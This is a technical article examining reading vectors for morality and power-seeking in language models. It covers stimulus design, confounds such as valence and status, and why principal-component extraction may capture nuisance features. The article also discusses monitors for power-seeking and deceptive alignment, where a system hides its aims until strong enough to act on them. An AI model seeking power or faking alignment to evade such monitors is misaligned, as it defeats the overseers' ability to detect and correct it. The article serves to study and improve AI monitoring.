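# Reading vectors for power-seeking and morality in language models, and what principal-component extraction captures

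## What a reading vector is and what was claimed for it

A reading vector is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states. The dot product of a state and the vector is a single number, which researchers take as a measure of how honest, moral or power-seeking a text is, or the model that produces it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named these vectors in *Representation Engineering* and extracted them for many concepts, including morality and power. The group, from the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, proposed them as a way to monitor what happens inside a model. It worked mostly with LLaMA-2-Chat, a family of open chat models that Meta released in 2023. Those models are long out of date and the figures obtained on them are now of historical interest, but surveys of the field from 2025 still describe the method as standard.

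### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In the LLaMA-2 models, each activation contains several thousand numbers. In models that write text from left to right, the activation at a given position depends on everything up to that position, so the activation at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. What a researcher can read from an activation depends on both its layer and its position. When Zou and colleagues looked for a model's estimate of how pleasant a scenario was, they got accurate readings from the token "happiness" in their prompt at the middle layers, and from the last token at the middle and later layers.

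Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only three entries and the reading vector for power is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The sentence "The general took control of the radio station" produces the activation (2, 5, 1) at its last token. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. "The clerk waited for the bus" produces (−1, 5, 0.5) and scores −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. A user of the vector would conclude that the first sentence contains more power. The score has no unit and can be interpreted only by comparing it with another text's score or with a threshold. The large middle entry affects neither score because v has a zero there, so this vector cannot detect anything the model stores in that entry.

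Using a single direction to read a concept from a model assumes that the model encodes the concept along one direction. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) call this the linear representation hypothesis in their survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. They distinguish a weak version, in which some features are linear, from a strong version, in which all of them are. They find much better support for the weak version, and cite work on a model of the board game Othello that encoded the state of the board in a strongly non-linear way. The weak version doesn't specify which features are linear, so morality may not be one of them even if that version is true.

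Researchers can find a direction in several ways. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, and its weights can serve as the vector. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. If the general and the clerk were the only two examples, the result would be (3, 0, 0.5). Zou and colleagues mainly used principal-component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and applied it to differences between activations. It needs no labels, which they counted as an advantage because human annotations introduce human bias and could not guide the search for representations that exceed human understanding.

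In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and sorted the ways of locating a concept into three families. Input reading gives the model texts related to the concept and computes a vector from the resulting activations. Output optimisation searches for a change to the activations that makes desired outputs more likely. Unsupervised feature learning extracts a large dictionary of features and then interprets each one. The 2023 method belongs to input reading, as do difference in means and most probes. Seven of the reviewed papers compared ways of calculating the vector. Difference in means performed best in six of them, and principal-component analysis ranked towards the bottom. Wehner and colleagues warn that the field lacks unbiased comparisons, so this ranking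 is provisional. Still, the best-known paper's use of the leading component is not enough reason to assume that it is the best available direction.

### Concepts and functions

Zou and colleagues presented their work as "top-down" research because they studied whole patterns of activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to explain a network from its neurons and the circuits between them. Zou and colleagues divided their work into reading, which locates a representation, and control, which alters it. Their procedure for reading is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), a name borrowed from brain imaging. To use it, researchers design stimuli and a task, collect the language model's activations as it processes the stimuli, and fit a linear model to those activations.

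The design depends on whether the target is a concept or a function. Zou and colleagues use "concept" to mean something a text can contain more or less of, such as truthfulness, risk or power. To find a concept's direction, they show the model texts that vary in the concept, along with a prompt to consider it. They then take the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They describe this as eliciting declarative knowledge, such as knowing which of two scenarios is riskier.

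A function is a process that the model carries out, such as lying or power-seeking, and the aim here is to capture procedural knowledge. The stimuli are pairs of prompts, one telling the model to perform the function and the other telling it not to, or to do the opposite. The group collected activations from every token of the response, reasoning that the model must be engaged in the function each time it produces a token. They used only chat models for this part of the work, because training on instructions gives a model a wide range of functions to perform.

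Morality and power each have vectors extracted by both methods, so "the power vector" can refer to either of two vectors. One comes from scenarios in which people hold more or less power. The other comes from a model instructed to play an ambitious or docile character, and it may not point in the same direction as the first.

The distinction between concepts and functions has also changed in later accounts. Bartoszcze and colleagues define a concept as a static property of the model, such as morality, and a function as a dynamic property, such as power-seeking. In the original procedure, however, the text varies from one concept stimulus to the next. A vector built from descriptions of right and wrong acts may show that the model can tell them apart. Calling this a property of the model in the same sense as its conduct assumes what needs to be tested.

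### The claim about monitoring

The case for reading a model's activations is that its outputs may hide information that its activations would reveal. Zou and colleagues supported this with results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Under standard scoring, which selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat was correct 29.9% of the time. A truthfulness vector applied to the same model's activations reached 69.8% with the better stimulus sets. Zou and colleagues attributed much of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model had the right answer but gave another.

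They also tested a baseline that asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, from "very low" to "very high". This raised accuracy to 59.2%, which closes roughly three quarters of the gap without access to activations. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the baseline scored 50.3% and the vectors between 49.6% and 54.2%. The vectors beat the baseline by a wide margin only in the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, where they scored at least 55% against 32.2%. The experiment therefore shows that standard scoring understates what the models could report, but it is weaker evidence that finding this out requires access to activations.

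The group then built a lie detector from an honesty vector. At each token, it adds up the negated honesty scores from the middle 20 layers, so a reader can see which words in a response coincide with high readings. The monitors for immorality and power-seeking follow the same pattern. Developers would like to detect power-seeking before a system acts, because power is useful for many goals and a capable system might therefore seek it whatever its goals are.

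Zou and colleagues made two separate claims about morality and power. They wrote that the concept vectors can be "valuable tools for monitoring the internal judgments of the model" in situations that are morally significant or involve power. They found the function vectors better for tracking a model's inclination to act immorally or pursue power. They illustrated the second claim with Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an openly available chat model, whose indicators for immorality and power-seeking rose where its output included the idea of threatening children with a firearm. The immorality indicator also rose over the words "use the gun" in harmless output, so they conceded that it may not reliably track the model's intent, if the model has any.

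In an appendix on existential risk, the group makes a bolder claim, that representation engineering helps researchers make progress on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims until it is strong enough to pursue its own. The gun example falls far short of that hope. A monitor for deceptive alignment would have to respond to what a system is disposed to do even when its words are innocent, but the indicator in the gun example responded to innocent words.

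Later research has mostly focused on other goals and concepts. Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering by its use in controlling behaviour, which makes reading a preliminary step. They list the concepts that at least five papers had tried to steer: truthfulness, harmfulness, toxicity, fairness, refusal, sentiment and privacy. The list includes neither morality nor power, and the 2023 paper is the only work they cite on controlling a model's apparent desire for power. Success rates for the listed concepts are close to perfect, though they note that failed attempts are less likely to be published.

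### What a vector might capture

Suppose that a power vector separates high-power from low-power texts well. At least three things could explain its success.

A reading vector for power-seeking may capture the concept of power, in which case it measures the model's representation of how much power someone in the text holds or uses. A monitor using this vector would correctly give a high reading for a chapter on the Roman emperors, but the reading would not indicate the model's own goals or what it is about to do.

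The vector may capture a stance, meaning the model's own evaluation of what the text describes or its own inclination toward it. A safety monitor needs this, but it is the hardest of the three possibilities to establish, because the function stimuli tell the model which character to play. A model that follows the instruction may represent the role it has to perform, or only the adjectives in the prompt, without having any lasting inclination of its own.

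The vector may instead capture a surface feature, meaning a property of the stimuli that happens to vary along with power or varies more than power does. Suppose the third entry in the earlier example grows with sentence length. A long, uneventful sentence about the clerk might then produce (−1, 5, 4), which scores −0.6 + 3.2 = 2.6, higher than the general's score. The vector will still look excellent as long as the powerful people in the test set appear in longer sentences. Zou and colleagues attribute some poor results on question-answering to superficial features that the first component had picked up. Bartoszcze and colleagues add that probing can confuse a concept with the task the model is performing. This applies directly to the concept prompts, where an activation taken just before the answer may reflect the word the model is about to write.

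The example vector puts a weight of 0.6 on one entry and 0.8 on another, while a real one spreads its weight over thousands of entries. The three explanations can all be true at once, and the practical question is how much each explanation contributes, and on which texts.

### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four types of experiment for evaluating a vector. Correlation experiments test whether the score correlates with the target, usually by measuring how accurately the score classifies texts not used to build the vector. Success on texts of a different kind is stronger evidence than success on similar ones. But a correlation alone is compatible with all three explanations above, because the concept, the stance and the surface feature may occur together in the test set.

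Manipulation experiments stimulate or suppress the activity and compare the model's behaviour with a baseline. Adding v to the general's activation gives (2.6, 5, 1.8) and raises the score from 2.0 to 3.0. The experimenter then checks whether the text the model writes also changes. If it does, the direction has a causal influence on the output. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show whether the model ordinarily relies on this direction when it deals with power, or whether adding the vector also changes other things.

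Termination experiments remove the activity by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along v, much as a lesion study disables a region of the brain. For the general, subtracting 2.0 × v = (1.2, 0, 1.6) from (2, 5, 1) leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), which has a score of zero. If the model then performs worse at the relevant task, the activity was necessary for it. If performance does not drop, the model may have the same information elsewhere.

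Recovery experiments remove the concept or function completely, then restore only the activity that the vector identifies. If performance returns, this indicates that the activity is sufficient. These experiments are analogous to rescue experiments in genetics, in which biologists restore a missing gene to see whether the organism regains the lost trait.

A vector can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zou and colleagues compared several directions for utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. The direction from logistic regression, a common linear probe, classified scenarios most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. Another direction, the difference between the activations for the words "love" and "hate", did well at both classification and steering, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. For morality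 and power, the group reported classification accuracy and experiments that changed behaviour, but no experiments that removed or restored either vector. The 2023 paper therefore does not establish whether these two directions are necessary or sufficient for anything the model does.

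## How the morality and power stimuli were built

A reading vector can only reflect differences in the texts used to extract it. For morality and power, Zou and colleagues placed short prompts around scenarios from existing datasets. Their method subtracts the activations of paired inputs, which tends to cancel what the inputs share and leave what differs, whether or not that difference is the target concept.

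### The morality scenarios

The morality texts come from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used it to test how well language models predict ordinary moral judgments. Zou and colleagues used one of its five tasks, Commonsense Morality. Each scenario is a first-person account of something the narrator did, labeled by whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. The labels therefore separate clear wrongs from everything else, which can include both kind acts and ordinary ones. Zou and colleagues describe the task as a collection of "morally right and wrong behaviors", but the labels don't distinguish morally right acts from neutral ones.

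Crowd workers wrote about 10,000 of the scenarios, each one or two sentences long. Each worker supplied one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Five workers then relabelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four agreed. The researchers also required neighbouring scenarios to have a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one into the other. Another 11,000 scenarios, one to six paragraphs long, come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also told the crowd workers to avoid divisive subjects such as capital punishment, so a vector extracted from these texts comes mostly from uncontroversial cases.

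Zou and colleagues used the scenarios without their labels. They pair stimuli at random by default and mention no exception for morality. Random pairing loses the advantage of the small edit distance, because it may put a sentence about a stolen wallet next to one about a wedding. If half of the scenarios are clearly wrong, about half of the random pairs will contain two scenarios with the same label, which will differ mostly in ways that have little to do with right and wrong. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that larger differences in the target concept usually give more consistent results, but they found that random pairs often worked well enough. They do not specify whether they used the short scenarios, the long ones or both. If they used both, some pairs would differ greatly in length.

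The stimuli reflect human judgment even without their labels, because crowd workers wrote the short scenarios to be wrong or not wrong, and other workers' votes decided which ones stayed in the dataset. The writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When ten annotators from India relabelled each short test scenario, their majority vote matched 93.9% of the labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. Still, the claim that unlabelled stimuli avoid annotation bias is weaker for a dataset that annotators wrote and filtered.

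### The power scenarios

For power, Zou and colleagues used a dataset that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. Zou and colleagues describe it as containing ranked sets of scenarios that vary in their degree of power. It builds on French and colleagues' 1959 classification of power, and each scenario is labeled with whichever of these kinds are relevant: coercive, reward, legitimate, referent, expert, informational, economic, political, military and personal. Coercive power is the ability to punish, and reward power is the ability to grant benefits. Legitimate power comes from an office or another accepted right to command, and referent power comes from other people's admiration.

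Zou and colleagues ran a separate scan for each kind of power, but the kinds overlap. A general who orders an arrest has military, coercive and legitimate power at once. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a multilingual study of power in dialogues, found that annotators disagreed most often over referent power, and that language models frequently labelled coercive and reward power as legitimate authority. Those findings concern other data, but they are a reason to doubt that ten scans would find ten separate directions. For example, a vector for coercive power might partly reflect the coercer's official position.

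The researchers formed power pairs from the labelled rankings, and found that pairs with a wider gap in power gave vectors that generalised better. This makes the power vector less unsupervised than the morality vector, because the rankings determined which texts the researchers compared. Wide gaps could also help for reasons other than power. For example, a cleaner at a ministry differs more in power from the minister than from a head of department, but also differs more in income and prestige. A vector that had captured prestige would benefit from the wider gap too, and would generalise well to new texts in which powerful people are prestigious.

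How Zou and colleagues made their other datasets may indicate what the power scenarios look like. They generated scenarios about risk, probability and monetary value by prompting OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, using an approach they credit to Pan and colleagues. In the risk prompt, they request a one-sentence background event, followed by possible actions that range from very risky to not risky. The actions must be in the first person and past tense, and must not describe the outcome. If the power scenarios came from a similar prompt, their shared background and grammar would remove some unwanted differences. But a language model prompted for examples of great power may often set them in boardrooms and armies, and the setting would then vary with the amount of power.

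### The four prompts

Zou and colleagues used four templates to extract the vectors. The concept templates keep the instruction fixed and change the scenario. The function templates use two opposed instructions.

| Vector | Instruction | Position of the scenario | Difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality (concept) | "Consider the acceptability of the action in the following scenario" | In the user's message | The scenario |
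| Power (concept) | "Consider the amount of power in the following scenario" | In the user's message | The scenario |
| Immorality (function) | "Pretend you're a highly moral person taking actions", or the same with "immoral" | In the model's reply | "Moral" or "immoral" |
| Power-seeking (function) | "Pretend you're" followed by "an ambitious, power-seeking" or "a docile, power-aversive" person, then "Tell me what you want to do" | In the user's message | The description of the person |

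An invented pair for the morality concept is "I found a wallet and returned it" and "I found a wallet and emptied it". The researcher inserts each sentence into the template, runs the model on both prompts and subtracts one final activation from the other. The sentences differ in moral acceptability, but also in whether the owner ends up happy and whether the narrator gains money. The prompt mentions acceptability but not morality, and rude or reckless behaviour can also be unacceptable.

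The prompt for the power concept concerns the amount of power in the scenario but doesn't specify whose power counts, so a high score from the resulting vector would not identify who holds the power. For example, "I told the board to close the factory" ranks above "I took the minutes when the board closed the factory" if the ranking concerns the narrator, but both scenarios contain a board that can close a factory.

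The immorality function requires only one sentence, for example "I locked the shop and walked home". The researcher supplies it as the model's reply after both the moral and the immoral instruction, and the model processes it as if it were its own. The researcher then takes an activation at every token of the sentence under each instruction and subtracts them position by position. Because the sentence is the same both times, its length and subject cancel, leaving the effect of the instruction on how the model processes it. A monitor, by contrast, would face a model that chooses its own words.

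For power-seeking, the sentence might be "I want to chair the meeting", which follows a description of an ambitious person in one prompt and of a docile person in the other. The published template puts this text in the user's message and leaves the model's reply empty, but the group's general procedure for functions takes activations from the reply. The mismatch may be an error in the appendix, since the placeholder for the text is named "output". If the template is accurate, the power-seeking vector comes from a model reading text from the user.

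Neither function template includes a neutral person, so the difference between an ambitious and a docile character could come mostly from ambition or mostly from docility. A text could therefore score lower on the resulting vector because it is more submissive than an ordinary text, even if it is no less power-seeking.

### Which token the method reads

For concepts, Zou and colleagues read the last token of the prompt by default, because that is where the model has to gather the information it needs to answer. Their utility prompt also allows reading the token that names the concept, because it ends with the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is", where "happiness" comes after the scenario. In the published morality and power prompts, "acceptability" and "power" come only before the scenario, so the activations at those words cannot contain information about it. These prompts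 also end with the marker that opens the model's reply, so the last token is formatting rather than a word about morality or power.

The choice of token affected how easily a misleading remark changed the reading. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues added a sentence in which the user suggested a random answer. For utility in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.7% at the last token, but only from 78.6% to 76.9% at the word "happiness". The smaller and larger models showed the same pattern. This may be because the last token carries part of the answer the model is about to give, including any deference to the user, while the earlier word is less affected by it. Zou and colleagues did not report this experiment for morality or power.

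The prompt template also matters. When Zou and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B the utility scenarios without the template, accuracy dropped greatly. They concluded that even stimuli that differ strongly may not produce strongly different activations unless the prompt asks about the concept. The question may bring out a judgment that the model would have made anyway, or it may give the model a task, in which case the vector captures the model's answer to that task. A monitor that scores ordinary text without a question would work better in the first case. Zou and colleagues made this comparison only for utility, so the size of the effect for morality and power is unknown.

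Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used dictionaries of features learned from the models' internal states to look for features that separated moral from neutral prompts. Most of the features they found responded much more to the word at the end of the prompt, such as "morally", than to what the prompt was about. In the 2023 concept templates, "acceptability" appears in both prompts of each pair, so it can't create a difference on its own. In the function template, "moral" appears in one prompt and "immoral" in the other, so the resulting vector could partly track the words themselves.

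### What else could differ within a pair

Zou and colleagues recommend pairs that differ only in the target. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models towards particular words, warns that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, and that the extracted direction may encode these differences. The table lists possible problems of this kind for each of the four contrasts. The 2023 paper did not test for them in morality or power.

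| Feature | Morality scenarios | Power scenarios | Moral or immoral role | Power-seeking or docile role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) | Wrong acts usually hurt someone | Power may please its holder and frighten others | "Immoral" is a negative word | "Ambitious" and "docile" have different connotations |
| Violence | Assaults are clearly wrong | Coercive and military scenes involve force | The immoral role may suggest violence | The power-seeking role may suggest force |
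| Status | Some wrongs are abuses of a senior position | Powerful people tend to have high rank | An immoral person may suggest low social standing | "Docile" suggests a subordinate |
| Wealth | Thefts and frauds involve money | Economic power depends on wealth | The immoral role may suggest greed | Ambition may suggest a wish for money |
| Length | Random pairs may mix short and long texts | High-power scenes may need more explanation | The two instructions may differ in token count | The two descriptions may differ in token count |
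| Assertiveness | Some wrongs consist of ordering people about | Powerful people give orders | The immoral role may suggest boldness | The two descriptions differ in it directly |
| Obedience to a role instruction | No role | No role | Chat training may make the immoral role harder to follow | The docile role resembles a compliant assistant |

Valence is an especially plausible confound for morality. Hendrycks and colleagues call Commonsense Morality a difficult version of sentiment prediction, in which a model predicts whether someone would react negatively to an act. They tested a classifier that averages word vectors and ignores word order. It scored 62.9% on the ordinary test set, where chance is 50%, so individual words partly predict the labels. It scored 44.0% on a harder test set of examples that two small models often got wrong. Selecting these examples reduced easy cues in the harder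 test set, but not in the rest of the data.

Assertiveness may connect the morality and power vectors. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a small model, BERT-base, on the moral labels and gave it a sentence in which the narrator urges a woman to undergo sterilisation. The model assigned a 37% probability that the narrator was clearly wrong when the verb was "advised", and 63% when it was "commanded". They regard this as sensitivity to framing, although a command is arguably worse than advice. "Commanded" also gives the narrator more power over the woman, so vectors extracted from such scenarios could overlap even if the model represents morality and power separately.

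Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about moral and immoral acts and made four versions of each by adding an irrelevant object that ranged from cheap to expensive. When Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, rated the sentences for economic value, its ratings correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings and only 0.24 with actual prices. But its moral ratings depended on the morality of the act and not on the price of the object. If the same asymmetry holds for reading vectors, moral content is more likely to distort a vector for economic power than wealth is to distort a vector for morality.

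A morality vector may also capture a general judgment of conduct that covers prudence and good manners. To separate these, Liga and colleagues built 227 pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens and have the same length. Some pairs differ in a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs. In 14 open models, the researchers located the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens) that most affected moral answers. When the prompt contained "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on the other standards as on morality. Removing them also reduced the models' separation of acceptable from unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for randomly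 chosen heads. The models therefore judge the ETHICS scenarios partly with components that also respond to bad manners and foolish risks. The models could usually name the right standard when asked, so they do represent the distinction, but a vector built from pairs that contrast only wrong acts with acceptable ones need not capture it.

*PowerBench* (2026) applies similar controls to power. It contains 576 requests of three types, written to differ only in the power move they encode. It balances the types across eight domains, including rank, wealth and status, and across contexts and scales. It also varies how much power the user already has, so a detector cannot rely on high status as a sign of power-seeking. In one request, for example, a new graduate without a reputation wants to be appointed to a post. Zou and colleagues do not mention such balancing in their account of the 2023 power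 scenarios.

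## How principal-component analysis turns activation differences into a vector

Zou and colleagues reduce the differences between paired activations to their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. The calculation has no information about morality or power, so whether the result captures the target concept depends on how much the differences vary with that concept compared with everything else. Seemingly minor choices, such as which text comes first in each subtraction, affect this variation.

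### From activations to a score

In an appendix, Zou and colleagues describe the procedure step by step. It starts with pairs of texts, usually between 5 and 128 pairs, and subtracts the activation for one text in each pair from the activation for the other. Suppose the sentence about returning the wallet produces the activation (6, 2) and the sentence about emptying it produces (2, 5). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, −3).

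The next step is to "normalize" each difference, a term the appendix doesn't define. It often means dividing a vector by its length, which would turn (4, −3), with length 5, into (0.8, −0.6). But in the appendix's procedure, the researcher also normalizes new activations with parameters obtained while fitting the principal-component model, which sounds more like subtracting a stored average. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), an adaptation of the group's public code for another software library, subtracts the average of its input vectors and doesn't scale them to length one. This doesn't establish what the 2023 group ran, partly because other code could rescale the differences before they reach this file.

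The researcher then fits the principal-component model to the differences. The dot product of a unit-length direction with each difference gives one number per pair, and the first principal component is the direction for which these numbers have the largest variance. Because variance measures spread around an average, standard implementations first centre the data by subtracting the average difference from every difference.

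Variance is the same along v and −v, so principal-component analysis may return either direction. To choose between them, the researcher scores the training texts and compares the scores with binary labels. Floyed's code counts how often the positive member of a pair scores higher and how often it scores lower. It reverses v if the lower score is more common and leaves v unchanged if the counts are equal.

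To score a new text, the researcher takes its activation at the same token position, normalises it and computes the dot product with v. Unlike the differences used to find v, this activation still contains whatever all the texts have in common. If the common part adds 30 to every score, two texts that would otherwise score 2.0 and −0.2 will score 32.0 and 29.8. The ranking stays the same, but a score of zero no longer marks a neutral text. This does not matter when comparing two scenarios to see which involves more power. However, a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold scores each text on its own, so its users need other data to set the threshold.

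### Why the order within a pair matters

Zou and colleagues give separate formulas for concepts and functions. For a concept, the inputs to the analysis are differences between the activations of two texts. For a function, the inputs are (−1)ⁱ(A⁺ − A⁻), where A⁺ is an activation under the experimental prompt, A⁻ is the matching activation under the reference prompt and i numbers the differences. The factor (−1)ⁱ reverses every other difference, so for power-seeking the first is ambitious minus docile, the second is docile minus ambitious, and so on. The paper gives no reason for this factor, but a short derivation explains it.

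Suppose that the positive activation minus the negative one is always m + e. The vector m is the part that all pairs share, which would ideally be the concept. The vector e is noise that differs from pair to pair, with an average of zero and a covariance matrix S, which records how much the noise varies in each direction. The researcher multiplies each difference by a sign s, which is +1 or −1, so the input to the analysis is

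d = s(m + e).

If half of the signs are positive and half negative, and the signs are unrelated to the noise, the average of d is zero and centring changes nothing. The variance of d along a unit vector u is then the average of (u·d)². Squaring removes s and leaves the average of (u·m + u·e)², which is (u·m)² plus the variance of the noise along u. The covariance matrix of the differences is therefore mm′ + S, where m′ is m written as a row and S is the covariance of the noise. The mm′ term adds the most variance along m, so the first component has a good chance of capturing the concept.

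If every pair has the same order, s is always +1 and the average of d is m. Centring subtracts m from every difference, which removes the shared difference, however large, and leaves only e, with covariance S. The first component is then the direction in which the pairs differ most from one another, which may be unrelated to what separates positive from negative texts.

The concept's contribution, mm′, disappears completely only if the differences are centred and every pair has the same order. Without centring, the analysis would maximise the average square instead of the variance, and same-order pairs would give mm′ + S, as evenly mixed pairs do. With centring, if a share p of the pairs has one order and the rest have the other, the covariance is 4p(1 − p)mm′ + S, so the loss grows gradually as the split becomes less even. An 80–20 split keeps 64% of the concept's contribution, and a 90–10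 split keeps 36%.

The concept formula has no alternating factor. This is harmless for morality if the researchers paired the scenarios at random, because the wrong act then comes first about half the time. The power pairs came from ranked scenarios, and the appendix gives no rule for which text comes first. If the higher-ranked scenario always came first, centring would remove the average difference in power. The power vector classified scenarios well above chance, so the researchers probably mixed the order. A reader who applied the formula as written to sorted pairs could extract a different vector.

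### An example with two axes

Suppose activations have two axes, one for the concept and one for a nuisance such as sentence length. Positive texts average 4 higher than negative texts on the concept axis, and the two classes have the same average on the nuisance axis. The noise in the differences has a variance of 1 on the concept axis and 10 on the nuisance axis. The squared gap on the concept axis is 16, so the derivation gives the following variances.

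| Pairs | Concept axis | Nuisance axis | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive and one negative, alternating order | 16 + 1 = 17 | 10 | Concept |
| Random pairs from two equally large classes | 8 + 1 = 9 | 10 | Nuisance |
| One positive and one negative, same order, centred | 0 + 1 = 1 | 10 | Nuisance |
| One positive and one negative, same order, not centred | 16 + 1 = 17 | 10 | Concept (largest average square) |

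Half of the random pairs are same-class pairs, whose average gap is zero, so the concept's contribution to the variance falls from 16 to 8. This leaves the variance along the concept axis slightly below that along the nuisance axis, and the first component switches to the nuisance axis. If the noise is normally distributed, a vector along the concept axis ranks the positive text above the negative one in more than 99.99% of mixed pairs, while a vector along the nuisance axis does so in 50%, no better than chance.

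With few pairs, the outcome also depends on chance. A variance estimated from 50 normally distributed values is typically off by about 20%, so a sample could easily reverse the order of variances of 9 and 10, or produce a component that lies between the axes. Real activations have thousands of axes on which this can happen. Zou and colleagues warn that a small fraction of runs may perform much worse than average because there are far fewer examples than dimensions. When they drew stimuli at random from a set of science questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 trials.

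When texts are paired at random, subtracting their activations achieves nothing. The covariance of the difference between two independent texts is twice that of a single text, so the first component is the same. In the example, the class averages lie at +2 and −2 on the concept axis, so individual texts have a variance of 4.5 on that axis (4 from the class averages and 0.5 from noise) and 5 on the nuisance axis, half the 9 and 10 for the differences. Apart from chance, then, a vector from randomly paired morality scenarios is the leading component of the scenarios' own activations. It will reflect morality only if moral acceptability is the largest source of variation in the activations at that token. The prompt to consider acceptability may help by enlarging this variation, which fits the large drop in accuracy that the group saw for utility when it removed the template.

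Matching the texts more closely also helps, because it reduces the nuisance variance S. Suppose the two texts in each pair are closer in length and S falls from 10 to 5. With alternating pairs, the variance along the concept direction is then 17, against 5 for the nuisance. Closer matching does not correct an error in the order, though. With same-order centred pairs, the concept variance is only 1 against 5, so the first principal component still follows the nuisance.

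The undefined normalising step could shift these figures. If it sets every difference to length one, it usefully limits the influence of pairs with a very large nuisance gap, but it also enlarges the small differences between texts of the same class. A mixed pair with the difference (4, 3) has 100 times the squared length of a same-class pair with the difference (0.3, 0.4), but after the division both count equally. The division also doesn't stop centring from removing the component that same-order pairs share. The differences (4, 3) and (4, −3) become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and centring removes the 0.8 from both.

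### What difference in means does with the same pairs

The main alternative, difference in means, does not use variance. It averages the differences, always taken as positive minus negative, and so estimates m directly. This average is exactly what centring removes when every pair is subtracted in the same order.

In the example, 40 pairs would give an estimate of about 4 on the concept axis and 0 on the nuisance axis, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.5. The estimated direction would typically be within about 7 degrees of the concept axis, and adding pairs would reduce the error further. More data would not help principal-component analysis in the two cases where it picks out the nuisance axis, because it would only identify that axis more reliably.

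Difference in means still can't separate a concept from a surface feature that always accompanies it. Suppose the positive texts are also longer, so that m = (4, 3). The average difference then points 37 degrees away from the concept axis. With alternating pairs, the variances are 17 and 19, the two axes are correlated, and the first principal component points 47 degrees away. It does worse because it reflects both the average length gap and the random variation in length. A classifier that divides each entry of m by the noise variance on its axis would use (4, 0.3), which is only about 4 degrees from the concept axis. It does better here because length is noisy, but a surface feature that accompanied the concept with little noise would skew its direction too.

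Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, made the theoretical case for using difference in means for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. They considered an ideal dataset in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*. Difference in means recovers v* exactly, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences are identical and so have no variance. They also proved that, for any distribution of pairs with finite averages, the mean difference is the vector that, when added to every negative activation, minimises the average squared distance to the positive partners.

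The theorem relies on the fact that an average minimises squared error, so its relevance depends on whether squared error is the right measure. It may be reasonable for steering, which aims to move negative activations to where the positive ones are. A monitor has to separate the two classes, and the example with m = (4, 3) shows that the vector that moves one class onto the other need not be the one that separates them best.

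The ideal case is also weaker evidence about the 2023 method than it seems, because Im and Li's formula for the method takes positive minus negative in every pair and leaves out the alternating sign. With the sign restored, the ideal differences would be v* and −v*, all the variance would lie along v*, and the first component would recover its direction exactly. Only the length of v* would be lost, and length does not affect how a reading vector ranks texts.

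Their data show that the first component can fail to capture the intended behaviour. They took activations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model for questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and plotted them along each method's vector. The vectors from difference in means and from a classifier separated the positive and negative answers. Along the first component of the differences, the answers overlapped, and they differed mainly in a direction almost perpendicular to it. Subtracting every pair in the same order and then centring the differences would produce this pattern. But the leading component of the activations themselves, which doesn't depend on pair order, failed in the same way, so other variation in these data must have outweighed the behaviour even where centring could not cancel it. Alternating the order might still have worked, because both members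 of a pair contain the same question and subtraction removes much of that variation, but they did not include it among the four methods they compared.

Im and Li then steered the model with each vector. For wealth-seeking, the tested behaviour closest to power-seeking, the average probability of the target answer was 63.8% with difference in means, 55.8% with the classifier and 53.7% with the first component of the differences. Part of this gap may come from vector length, because they scaled the first component to length one before multiplying it by at most 3, while difference in means kept its natural length before the same multiplication. A short vector may steer weakly even if it points the right way, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reading than the plot is.

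### Other ways to handle the sign

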